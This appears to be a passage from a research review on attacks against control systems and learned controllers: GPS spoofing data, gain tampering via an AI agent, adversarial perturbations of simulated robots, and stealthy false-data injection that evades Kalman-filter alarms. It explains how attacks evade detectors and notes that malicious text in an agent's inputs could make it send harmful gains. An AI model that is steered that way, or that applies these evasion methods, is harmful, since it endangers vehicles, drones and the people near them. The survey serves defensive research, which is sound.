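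A separate IATA database collects data recorded on board and shows only losses of GPS. The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025) gives the association's estimate of 59 losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022. The 2025 figure is about a hundred times the rate of jamming reports in 2023 and 2024. The years differ, but much of the gap is probably because the aircraft's equipment records a loss automatically, while someone has to file an incident report. Spoofing may be undercounted even more, since a successful false position looks normal.

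Few of these events end in an accident. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents from all causes among 38.7 million flights in 2025. At 59 GPS losses per 1,000 flights, there were more than 40,000 losses for every accident. Crews and backup instruments evidently cope well with a missing position, but the figures do not measure how well they cope with a false one.

At sea, the best evidence of falsification comes from a Georgia Institute of Technology study of AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to satellite navigation, summarises the results in *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026). The researchers found 31 areas with persistently abnormal GPS activity, and at least 22 showed strong evidence of large-scale spoofing, including ships that reported physically impossible movements. They detected such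 activity in the Red Sea months before the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground off Jeddah in May 2025, which RNTF lists among the accidents attributed to spoofing.

Other maritime figures are harder to interpret. A picture caption in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) gives an unsourced figure of up to 1,000 ships a day affected by jamming near the Strait of Hormuz. Only about 30 ships a day were passing through the strait in late September, so the figure, if correct, must include vessels at anchor or elsewhere in the region. The caption also describes lost positions, not false ones. UKMTO stated in August 2026 that reports of satellite-navigation interference were below their March peak, and JMIC described the interference in September as recurring. Both use "interference", which covers jamming and spoofing.

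Each of these incidents could have happened without a learned controller. Conventional instruments, autopilots and human crews all use satellite positions, and Stuxnet predates the use of deep networks for control. The incidents show that attackers can falsify the inputs a learned controller might depend on, but not how such a controller would respond.

### Where the split breaks down

Sensor messages and control software often share a network, so an attacker who can alter the messages may also be able to reach the controller's computer. Stuxnet did both. The stolen credentials and software flaws that Shereen and colleagues describe for measuring devices could also give access to a controller. This seriously weakens the case that the second route is easier than reaching the controller, but it hardly affects the other two, since neither disturbing a sensor nor sending a false report gives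 the attacker access to a computer. Even on a shared network, the measuring devices are many and scattered, while the controller may be a single machine in a guarded building. An attacker who did take over that machine could issue commands directly and would need false readings only to hide the result.

Secrecy can also fail without a break-in, because some controllers are public. Robot developers, for example, sometimes publish trained models in full. Anyone can then compute the most harmful readings on an exact copy, which makes the attack white-box. Learned controllers for power grids are less open for now, and Chen and colleagues complain that many implementation details and much of the code are not public. They want shared benchmarks and standard algorithms, which would make the controllers easier to test and also easier to imitate.

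A newer design exposes the parameters themselves. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *Stable but Unsafe*, consider systems in which an AI agent, often on a separate computer, sends new settings to a controller while it runs. The settings they study are gains, the numbers by which the controller multiplies its estimate of the plant's state:

    command = −K × (estimated state) + reference

K is a table of gains that the agent replaces every second. For the vehicle in Eslami and Yu's simulation, it has eight gains. An attacker can swap the table in transit, or put malicious text in the material the agent reads to make the agent send a harmful table. Eslami and Yu describe the attacker using the three axes of Teixeira and colleagues, which they extend to this new channel.

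An alarm based on residuals will not detect the change. The estimator that predicts the readings receives the same command as the plant, so the command's effect cancels out when it compares the two. The estimation error follows

    error_{t+1} = (A − LC) × error_t + noise

where A describes how the plant moves by itself, C which quantities the sensors measure, and L how strongly the estimator corrects itself. K does not appear, so no choice of gains changes the residual.

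A second check could reject any gains that would make the system unstable, but stability only means that disturbances die out eventually. A two-variable system shows how much can happen first:

    next x = 0.9x + 10y
    next y = 0.9y

At each step, both variables shrink by a tenth and y also adds to x. The system is stable, but if x starts at 0 and y at 1, x climbs to about 39 after nine steps before falling below 0.03 by step 100. In the vehicle simulation, harmful gains that passed the stability check raised the largest temporary amplification of a disturbance from 3.07 to 244.3, a factor of almost 80. The peak came one second after the change.

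Eslami and Yu chose the worst of 1,000 random candidates, a change about as large as the original gains. Their simulation also used a linear model, in which a disturbance can grow with no physical limit. A real vehicle's steering would reach its limits well before an amplification of 244, so the number is a sign of lost control, not a prediction of how far the car would swerve.

This attack targets the controller rather than its readings. It has no counterpart when the policy is frozen and stored on the device, as is usually assumed for learned controllers. But when the gains travel over a network, the agent's messages need as much protection as the sensors'. Authentication would stop an attacker from swapping the gains in transit, but not from corrupting the agent, which would then send harmful gains with valid credentials. Even an eavesdropper who changes nothing learns the gains, K, and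 could use this white-box knowledge to plan a sensor attack.

The broadest objection comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Security engineers have since applied Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers and generally assume that an attacker will learn the design. On this view, a controller's safety should not depend on keeping its parameters secret.

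A policy's parameters make a poor secret key. The owner of a leaked cipher key can replace it in moments, whereas replacing a policy means training and validating a new one. Using a good cipher key also reveals nothing about it, but an observer can learn something about how a policy works from every command it issues, and an attacker with enough examples can train an imitation.

A more modest defence of gray-box research accepts the principle and treats secrecy as an extra obstacle for the attacker. Shereen and colleagues assume a well-informed attacker because they want to know the worst that could happen. A gray-box study examines how much harm someone could do with less knowledge. An attack that succeeds under these conditions is more worrying than one that succeeds with full knowledge, because more people could attempt it. If the attack fails, that is weak evidence that the controller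 is safe, since an attacker who has obtained the parameters might still succeed.

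## Simulated robots: a limit on the size of each false reading

Most studies of attacks on learned controllers assume that the attacker can change every sensor reading, but each one only slightly. They usually test the attacks on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The policy receives joint angles, speeds and similar readings, sends commands to the motors, and earns reward mainly for moving forward. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps, but in most tasks it ends early if the robot falls.

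### The state-adversarial model

Zhang and colleagues gave this threat model its usual form in 2020 and named it the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem, has five parts: the possible states, the available actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward for each move, and a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The state-adversarial version adds a sixth part, the allowed set B(s), which contains every false state that the attacker may report when the true state is s. In the robot experiments, that set is

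    B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

where ŝ is the reported state and ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 0.05, every reading can be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction, all at the same time. The model treats the list of readings as the complete state, so s here does the work of both s_t and o_t in the earlier notation.

Because the policy is frozen, finding the best attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem. From the attacker's side, the victim and the robot together behave like a single machine. The attacker's action is the false state ŝ. The victim responds with a command, the robot moves, and the attacker earns the negative of whatever the victim earns. A large penalty rules out reports outside B(s). The probability of the next state s' is

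    P̂(s' | s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a | ŝ) P(s' | s, a)

which depends only on the true state and the attacker's choice. A Markov decision process requires nothing more, so any reinforcement learning method can search for the attack. If the victim kept learning, π would change and these probabilities would change with it.

The reward that the victim can still expect under the best attack, V(s), satisfies

    V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of  Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) [ R(s, a, s') + γ V(s') ]

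where R is the reward for one move. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeating this calculation from any starting guess converges to the right answer.

The term γV(s') makes the attacker plan ahead. Suppose a robot earns 10 points a step with true readings, and a run lasts ten steps. One allowed false reading makes the robot stumble, so it earns 4 points for that step but keeps its balance. Another lets it earn 8 points for that step but tips it forward, so it falls and earns nothing more. An attacker who looks only one step ahead chooses the stumble every time and leaves the robot with 40 points, while one who plans further ahead chooses the tip and leaves it with 8.

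Small false readings can do harm even without an oversensitive neural network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent with no network crosses a grid to a target by the best possible route. The attacker could report only a cell next to the true one, but neighbouring cells can call for opposite moves, so the false reports repeatedly sent the agent into a trap and kept it from ever reaching the target. A controller that also used its past reports and actions, with just eight internal memory states, almost cancelled the attack.

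### How the standard attacks choose false readings

The baseline attack is random noise. At each step the attacker draws every error at random between −ε and +ε. This requires no knowledge of the victim, or even of the true readings if the errors are added to them.

The maximal action difference attack searches for the allowed reading that moves the command furthest from the original. The search follows the policy's gradients, so the attacker needs the policy's parameters. Zhang and colleagues add random jitter to the search steps because the gradient of the difference is zero at the true reading and gives the search no direction. The attack ignores what the altered command will do, so it may choose a large change to an arm's motion over a smaller change to a foot's motion that would make the robot fall.

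A third approach steers the victim towards the command with the lowest estimated value. The attacker starts from the true reading and repeats

    ŝ ← ŝ − η × (gradient of Q(s, π(ŝ)) with respect to ŝ)

moving ŝ back inside B(s) whenever it leaves. Here Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after command a in state s, and η is the step size. Q takes the true state because the robot moves from where it really is. An earlier version of this attack used the false state in both places, and Zhang and colleagues found the corrected one more successful.

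The earlier version also relied on the Q function from the victim's training, which a deployed controller does not use and may not have. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed Robust Sarsa, which learns its own estimate of Q from runs of the frozen victim. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards the reward received plus γ times the estimate for the next state and command. A penalty discourages estimates that jump when the command changes slightly, since such jumps would misdirect the search. The estimate assumes the victim receives true readings from the next step onwards, so Robust Sarsa chooses the reading that would do most harm if it were the last false one.

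Only the learned adversary and PA-AD solve the planning problem directly. The learned adversary, from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, is a second neural network that takes in the true state and outputs an error for every reading. The training program trims each error to the budget, passes the false state to the victim, and records the negative of the victim's reward as the adversary's reward. A reinforcement learning method such as PPO then uses these rewards to improve the adversary. The attacker has to run the victim but doesn't need its gradients.

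PA-AD, short for Policy Adversarial Actor Director, splits the work in two. In Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, a "director" learns which command would be most harmful in each state, and an "actor" uses the victim's parameters to find the allowed reading that brings the victim closest to that command:

    choose ŝ in B(s) to minimise ‖π(ŝ) − target command‖

The split makes the learning problem smaller. The Ant has 111 readings but only eight motors, so the director chooses eight numbers per step instead of the 111 that the learned adversary chooses. Sun and colleagues proved that the best director, paired with an exact actor, produces the most harmful attack that the budget allows, though in practice training finds only an approximation.

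| Attack | Victim's parameters | Information about rewards | Practice against the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | no | none | none |
| Maximal action difference | yes | none | none |
| Lowest value, original version | yes | value function from the victim's training | none |
| Robust Sarsa | yes | rewards from recorded runs | none, only recordings |
| Learned adversary | no | rewards from practice runs | many runs |
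| PA-AD | yes | rewards from practice runs | many runs |

All of these except random noise also need the live readings. Of the stronger attacks, only the learned adversary works without the victim's parameters. Its designers call that black-box access, but the attacker still needs the rewards and a place to run the victim on chosen false readings. Someone might get all of this without the parameters by buying the same robot with sealed software. Training the adversary on the target robot itself would mean attacking that robot throughout training.

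### What the attacks did to walking robots

Sun and colleagues report the average reward per run for policies trained with PPO and no defence. All of these figures except those for PA-AD also appear in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues.

| Robot | Readings | ε | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
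| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Every attack in a row had the same limit on error size, so the differences come from how the attacker chose the errors. On the Ant, random errors reduced the reward by 7%, while the two learned attacks pushed it below zero. Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that Robust Sarsa made the robot stop, while the learned adversary made it travel away from its goal. PA-AD did the most damage on three of the four robots. On the HalfCheetah, the learned adversary did more damage than PA-AD, although it had less information.

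These numbers vary a good deal from policy to policy. The Walker2d policy in the table lost about a third of its reward to random noise and about a third to maximal action difference. In the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, another Walker2d policy, also trained with PPO, lost only about 3% to each at the same ε. Robust Sarsa cut the reward of both policies by at least 70%. In the 2020 paper, an attack also cut the reward of a simulated humanoid with 376 readings from 5,271 to 884.

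Policies trained to resist attacks did better against the learned adversary but could still fail against a stronger attack. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed training that penalises changes in the command. An Ant policy trained this way earned 4,292 without an attack and 2,511 against the learned adversary, but PA-AD reduced the same kind of policy to −1,296. Both attacks had the same budget, so the learned adversary was weaker than the budget allowed.

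The most thorough test so far used far more attackers to try to avoid this. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 2,328 attackers against each policy: 1,296 versions of PA-AD, 600 learned adversaries and 432 versions of Robust Sarsa, each with different training settings. Earlier studies used 30 to about 200. The table compares the 2020 penalty method with the training method that held up best on each robot. The new methods adjust the weight of the penalty during training to keep the estimated loss under attack below a chosen limit.

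| Robot | Training | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2020 penalty | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| HalfCheetah | best new method | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4,818 | 4,831 |
| Hopper | 2020 penalty | 3,555 | 1,363 | 1,129 | 1,141 |
| Hopper | best new method | 2,617 | 1,526 | 1,487 | 1,525 |
| Walker2d | 2020 penalty | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
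| Walker2d | best new method | 5,585 | 4,849 | 4,845 | 4,644 |

The best HalfCheetah policy lost less than 4% of its reward to the worst attack, and the best Walker2d policy lost 17%. At the same budgets, the undefended policies from 2021 lost all of their reward on HalfCheetah and 82% on Walker2d. Hopper remains vulnerable, with a loss of 43%, and the policy that performs best under attack also makes the robot much slower when nobody attacks it. These figures make the defenses look somewhat better than they are, because Andam and colleagues searched many training settings and reported the policy that performed best under attack, whereas the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues reported the median of 21 training runs for each of its robustly trained policies. The Walker2d result also varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations between about 1,300 and 2,000.

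The same experiment gives the clearest evidence so far on how much knowing the victim's parameters helps an attacker. It tested eight training methods on three robots, for 24 cases in total. In 15 of them, the learned adversary, which does not use the parameters, left the victim with less reward than PA-AD did, even though PA-AD had more than twice as many attempts. Many of the gaps are much smaller than the variation between runs, so the results do not show that the learned adversary is the better attack. But on these robots, keeping the parameters secret would have done little to stop an attacker who could practise on the policy. The experiment left out the Ant, where the large number of readings had given PA-AD its biggest advantage.

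Training the 600 learned adversaries took about 275 processor-hours per policy, or less than half an hour each, so computing power is not much of an obstacle either. Choosing the right adversary is harder. The same three researchers, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), found in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one policy often produce a weak one against another. A tester who tries only a few settings can therefore conclude that a policy is robust when the attack was just badly tuned. A real attacker would also need to try many candidates on the victim, or on something very like it, to learn which one works.

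### What ε means on a real sensor

The budgets in these tables are not in metres or degrees. Before a reading reaches the policy, the software subtracts the reading's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies. Zhang and colleagues apply the limit to these normalised values, so the largest physical error in reading i is

    ε × σ_i

where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reading. For a speed with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, ε = 0.05 allows an error of 0.1 metres per second. For a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians, it allows 0.015 radians, or a little under one degree.

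Normalising puts readings in different units on a common scale, but it also makes the limit on each false reading depend on how much that reading varies as the robot moves, regardless of how accurate the sensor is. Two policies for the same robot can therefore have different limits in physical units at the same ε. If one policy runs faster and its speed varies twice as much as the other's, an attacker may change its speed reading by twice as much.

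The budgets also differ between tasks for no stated physical reason. In the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, ε is 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.3 for a pendulum that the controller must keep upright, and 1.5 for Reacher, a small arm that moves its tip to a target. The Reacher budget allows an error of 1.5 standard deviations, which is large. Later studies mostly keep the same values so that their results are comparable.

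Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, looked for a more principled way to set the limit. For an aircraft and several other systems, they used the normal range given in the documentation. Their robot benchmarks did not specify which disturbances were acceptable, so for each robot they started at 0.001 and raised the limit in steps of 0.0005 until random disturbances made every available policy fail at least once in 1,000 simulations. The limit therefore depends on how much disturbance the attacked policies can withstand. The robot values also do not carry over to measurement attacks, because the attacker moves the robot itself and does not falsify its readings.

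A useful budget must also leave the task solvable. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning (2026)* notes that disturbances compound over a run, so an attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable for any policy, while the policy learns little from a weak one. The right range of attack strengths depends on the task and could not be set from a sensor's data sheet alone.

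### Limits over a whole run

A limit on each step says little about the total. Walker2d has 17 readings, and with ε = 0.05 the largest ℓ2 size of the errors in one step is

    0.05 × √17 ≈ 0.21

If the attacker uses the full budget for 1,000 steps, the ℓ2 size over the run is

    0.05 × √(17 × 1,000) ≈ 6.5

For the Ant, with 111 readings and ε = 0.15, the figures are about 1.6 and 50.

If a threat model capped the ℓ2 size for the whole run at 6.5 but set no limit per step, the attacker could save the budget for the most important moments. The last column shows the error in a speed reading with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second.

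| Steps attacked | Error in each of the 17 readings | Error in the speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 3.2 |

With the same total ℓ2 budget, attacking a tenth of the steps allows errors about three times as large as attacking every step. If 0.21 were the total for the whole run, an attacker acting at every step would have only 0.0016 per reading. An ℓ2 budget therefore means little unless the threat model states what period it covers.

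#### Limits on change between steps

A per-step limit allows the error to swing from one extreme to the other between readings. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, object that real disturbances seldom behave like this: wind that blows hard to the southeast does not normally blow to the northwest a moment later. They keep the usual limit and add a second one:

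    ‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε   and   ‖δ_{t+1} − δ_t‖ ≤ ε̄

They usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε. With ε = 0.05 and ε̄ = 0.01, an error needs five steps to grow from zero to its maximum and ten to swing from one extreme to the other. Once ε̄ exceeds 2ε, the second limit has no effect, because no allowed swing is larger than 2ε.

Liang and colleagues found that the extra limit made attacks stronger against policies trained with an earlier defence called WocaR. The attacks did the most harm when ε̄ was about 0.02 and less as the limit loosened. The extra limit gives attackers no new options, since every attack that obeys both rules also obeys the first. As Liang and colleagues also suggest, the second rule probably helps by narrowing the search, which makes a steady push in one direction easier to find. If so, the attackers trained under the looser rule missed a better attack that was open to them. The reward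 a policy keeps in a norm-bounded test is thus only an upper estimate of what it would keep under the worst attack.

#### Limits on when the attacker acts

A timing budget caps the number of steps at which the attacker interferes:

    (number of steps with δ_t ≠ 0) ≤ K

Falsifying only selected video frames suits an attacker who has access only now and then or wants to leave few traces. According to *ARB4WM (2026)*, a benchmark for attacks on controllers that learn a model of their surroundings, earlier work showed that this can still spoil long-run behaviour.

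Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe three common attack schedules: every step, every Nth step, or only critical states, where the policy strongly prefers one action. They measure that preference by converting the Q-values of the available actions into shares that add up to 1 and taking the variance of the shares. For the earlier car, the Q-values for braking and coasting were 5.1 and 5.0 in one situation and 9 and 1 in another. The shares are about 0.52 and 0.48 in the first situation, with a variance near zero, and about 0.9997 and 0.0003 in the second, with a variance of about 0.25. An attacker with few chances should save them for the second situation, where the wrong action loses far more expected reward. Such decisions may also be harder to reverse with small false readings, because the Q-values are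 further apart. To time attacks this way, the attacker needs the Q-values or a good approximation of them.

An attacker on a live system also has to finish each calculation before the next reading arrives. Tekgul and Marchal rule out methods that try many false readings on the victim or rewind the task, since neither is possible on a running system. Before the attack, their method uses a copy of the victim's network and the states from one recorded run to search for a single pattern of errors that changes the chosen action in as many of those states as possible. During the attack, it adds that pattern to every input, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds. On three Atari games, patterns that changed no pixel by more than 1% of its range reduced the agents' scores by up to 100%. The approach also worked on two simulated robots.

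In principle, an attacker using a fixed pattern does not need live readings, unlike in nearly every other attack on a learned policy. The attacker needs the parameters and one recorded run beforehand, and then adds constant errors to the sensor readings. Because the errors are constant, they also satisfy any limit on change between steps, except when the attack begins. The attack resembles the bias injection of Teixeira and colleagues, but is applied to a neural network instead of water tanks.

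### A limit borrowed from images

Control research took the norm budget from image recognition, where researchers wanted to show that a picture could look unchanged to a person and still fool a network. They used a small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance as a convenient stand-in for "looks the same". Schott and colleagues trace attacks on reinforcement learning back to this work. The reasoning still holds for Atari games, where the policy's input is a screen image and Zhang and colleagues limit each pixel's change to 1/255 of its range, one step of brightness. But invisibility doesn't justify the limit in Walker2d, where the input is 17 joint angles and speeds that nobody checks by eye.

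Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give another reason for the ℓ∞ limit in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, saying that it fits measurement error, sensor noise and attackers who intercept messages. It describes the first two fairly, but an attacker who can rewrite a message can put any number in it, so only a check at the receiving end would keep the error small. Tekgul and Marchal instead justify the small norm by the need to avoid detection. Whether an error escapes detection depends on the alarm and on how the errors develop over time.

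The ball of allowed errors also fits poorly with the access real attackers are likely to have, since someone who has taken over a single device can change one reading by a lot. The ball even permits readings that contradict each other. Suppose a joint angle may be wrong by up to 0.015 radians in either direction and the controller takes 100 readings a second. Switching the error from one extreme to the other moves the reported angle by 0.03 radians in a hundredth of a second. That implies a speed of 3 radians per second, while the joint's speed sensor may read zero. In practice, a simple comparison of the two would expose the attack.

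Much of this criticism applies to the ℓ∞ ball, not to the state-adversarial model. Zhang and colleagues define B(s) as any set of states, chosen for the task, and use the ℓ∞ ball only in their experiments. The proof that finding the best attack is a reinforcement learning problem also holds for other sets, including one in which a single reading can take any value and the rest stay true. The model can also limit how much the error changes between steps if the state records the previous error.

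The norm does allow fair comparisons. The budget for Walker2d has been 0.05 since 2020, so a result from 2026 can be compared with one from 2021. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give a similar reason for using the norm, which is that many earlier studies had used it.

The norm also makes some guarantees possible. If a command were simply 0.8 times one reading minus 0.5 times another, and each reading could be wrong by 0.05, the command could shift by at most

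    0.05 × (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.065

A neural network has many layers of such sums with simple curves between them. Oikarinen and colleagues pass the range of possible values through one layer at a time to get limits on the output that hold for every allowed false reading, though these limits can be much wider than the true range. For agents that choose from a short list of actions, they also use the limits to test a policy without training an attacker. At each step they work out which actions some allowed reading might trigger, and make the agent take the one that the agent rates lowest. This avoids the tuning problem that Andam and colleagues identified, but it looks only one step ahead. Certified defences build on the same kind of calculation.

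A guarantee of this sort holds whatever the attacker knows, even if that includes all the parameters, which no test with trained attackers can establish. But it limits only how much the command can change at one step, and it is difficult to derive from this a limit on the change in reward over a whole run. A theorem by Zhang and colleagues connects the two, but it contains a very large constant. Andam and colleagues corrected the constant, which at a 1% discount per step only raises it from about 19,800 to 20,000 times the largest one-step reward. They also replaced the worst state with an average over the states that the policy visits, so one oversensitive but rarely visited state no longer dominates the result. Even so, the theorem is informative only for very small changes in the command probabilities. A guarantee at ε = 0.05 also does not cover an attacker who controls one speed sensor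 and reports a value two standard deviations from the truth.

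## Vehicles and drones with an alarm: a limit on detectability

Whether a speed reading two standard deviations from the truth reveals an attack depends on what the system can compare it with. A vehicle or drone usually compares it with a prediction. Earlier false readings can corrupt that prediction, as in the car-following example, so that a reading far from the truth matches it perfectly. Researchers who study such systems therefore limit the attack's chance of being detected, but not the size of the false readings.

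### The Kalman filter and the χ² alarm

The prediction usually comes from a Kalman filter. Besides smoothing the readings, the filter uses a built-in model of the plant to predict each one:

    prediction = model(last estimate, last command)
    z = reading − predicted reading
    new estimate = prediction + L × z

Here z is the residual and L is the gain, which is larger for precise sensors than for noisy ones. Suppose a drone's filter predicts an altitude of 10.0 metres, the altimeter reports 10.6 metres and L is 0.2. The residual is 0.6 metres, so the new estimate is 10.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 10.12 metres. For nonlinear plants, engineers use an extended Kalman filter, which recomputes a linear approximation at each step. The controller acts on the estimate, so an attacker who shifts the estimate also shifts the plant.

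The filter also calculates S, a table of how much the residuals should vary in normal operation and how far they should vary together. The χ² (chi-squared) alarm uses S to turn the residuals into one number:

    g = zᵀ S⁻¹ z,  with an alarm if g > η

For a single sensor, g is the squared residual divided by its variance in normal operation. If the altitude residual has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, a residual of 0.6 metres gives g = 0.36 / 0.09 = 4. With bell-curve noise, g exceeds 6.6 about once in a hundred readings. A designer who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate therefore sets η to 6.6, and a residual below about 0.77 metres does not trigger the alarm.

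With several sensors, the alarm depends on the direction of the residuals as well as their size. Suppose two residuals have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. Residuals of +1 and +1 give g = 1.1, while +1 and −1 give g = 10, which is above the 1% threshold of 9.2. Both pairs have the same size in every Lp norm, but only the pair with opposite signs sets off the alarm.

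### What counts as a successful attack

Khazraei and colleagues use a definition with two numbers. An attack is (ε, α)-successful if

    P(g_t > η) ≤ ε   at every step of the attack, and
    ‖x_t − x̂_t‖ ≥ α   at one step or more

where x_t is the true state and x̂_t the filter's estimate. This ε is a probability and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget in the robot experiments. In most of their tests it is 0.01, the same as the normal false-alarm rate. No term in the definition limits the false readings themselves. The second number, α, measures how wrong the filter is, which is not quite the same as harm. For a drone it combines errors in metres, in radians and in their rates of change.

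During the attack, the gray-box and black-box attackers both see the live readings, and the gray-box attacker also has the filter's state estimate from the previous step. Both prepare by practising falsifying readings on the target system, another unit of the same system, or a model of it. They get the filter's predicted states and gains directly or by running a copy of the filter, and they have the function the filter uses to turn a state into expected readings.

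The attacker in Khazraei and colleagues' method runs a copy of the filter, whose prediction step is itself a model of the plant. The method is therefore model-free, as they call it, only in the sense that the attacker needs no other plant model. The controllers under attack are conventional, and only the program that generates the false readings is a neural network.

### When a hidden error can grow without limit

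For a linear plant, the most effective trick is simple. The attacker sends the filter the reading it expects, plus some noise φ:

    false reading = predicted reading + φ

The residual is then just φ. If φ varies no more than normal sensor noise would make the residual vary, g stays below the threshold as often as usual. The filter's corrections, however, no longer carry any information about the plant. Commands move the true state and the predicted state by the same amount, so they cancel out of the difference between the two, leaving

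    error at next step = A × current error + noise

where A describes how the plant moves by itself. With true readings, the filter's corrections would keep the error small. Now it depends on A. Take a plant with a single state, ignore the noise, and start with an error of 0.1, which ordinary noise could easily produce.

| Step | Error if A = 1.1 | Error if A = 1 | Error if A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
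| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| 30 | 1.74 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 48 | 9.70 | 0.10 | 0.0006 |
| 49 | 10.67 | 0.10 | 0.0006 |

With a factor of 1.1, the false reading is more than 10 units from the truth after 49 steps, but the residual is no larger than at the start. With a factor of 0.9, the plant's own dynamics shrink the error toward zero, so the attack has no lasting effect.

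Khazraei and colleagues take the general result from earlier work. With a linear plant and a standard Kalman filter, an attacker can reach an arbitrarily large α if and only if the plant is unstable and the attacker controls every sensor that responds to one of its growing motions. For example, a falling pendulum changes both its angle and its speed of rotation, so an attacker who falsifies only the angle leaves a true speed reading that soon disagrees with the prediction. If the plant is stable, the hidden error is bounded, but it may still be large enough to do damage.

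Cars are on the border between stable and unstable. Only steering brings a car back to the centre of its lane, so its sideways position behaves like the column for A = 1. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, published in October 2026, shows that an attacker can still build up an error in this case with a small, constant bias in the residual. If the bias adds 0.01 to the hidden error at each step, the error reaches 10 after 1,000 steps. With A = 0.9, the same bias never raises the error above 0.1.

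The paper also argues that on a truly unstable plant the injected error would grow fast enough to reveal the attack. This does not follow if the attacker controls every sensor that responds to the growth, because the alarm receives only the sum of the true reading and the injected error, and that sum stays normal.

Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, extended the theory to nonlinear plants and adopted a much stricter definition of stealth, under which no detector can do better than a random guess. They proved that an attacker with complete knowledge can meet this standard and still do harm if two runs of the plant that start from slightly different states come together under control but drift apart without it. Many machines that need a controller have both properties.

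### A pendulum, a car and a drone

Khazraei and colleagues trained networks to find such attacks on nonlinear systems. The gray-box attacker uses a feed-forward network, which calculates each false reading from the current readings and the filter's last estimate. The black-box attacker uses a recurrent network, which carries its own memory from one step to the next and can learn to track something like the missing estimate. Training minimises, over many simulated runs,

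    g − w × (true reading − reading implied by the estimate)²

where w sets how much the attacker values damage over stealth. The attacker does not know the true state, so the true reading stands in for it. Each run lasts T steps, and a longer run lets the network practise on larger deviations.

The table gives the share of 100 test runs in which each attack succeeded, for the longest training runs. Khazraei and colleagues also tried attacks based on the linear theory, which treats the plant as behaving everywhere as it does near its normal position.

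| System | Readings falsified | Deviation reached | Gray-box | Black-box | Linear theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | both | 45 degrees from upright | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Pendulum | both | complete fall | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Car at 25 m/s | sideways position, heading | 10 m from lane centre | 100% | 100% | – |
| Car at 25 m/s | sideways position, heading | 14 m from lane centre | 99% | 82% | – |
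| Drone | all nine | estimation error of 1 | 100% | 91% | 0% |
| Drone | all nine | estimation error of 9 | 53% | 43% | 0% |

The linear attacks worked only near the starting position. Further out, the false readings stopped matching the filter's predictions and set off the alarm. The learned attacks also failed without enough training. No pendulum attack succeeded with 50 training steps, but every attack brought the pendulum down with 170.

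The drone was supposed to hover at a height of 10 metres. Pushing it in a chosen direction was harder than misleading its filter. Along one horizontal axis, the black-box attack moved it 1 metre in only 10% of runs, against 68% for the gray-box attack. Along the other, the black-box attack succeeded in 90% of runs and the gray-box attack in 95%. The error of 9 in the table therefore doesn't show how far the drone moved in any particular direction.

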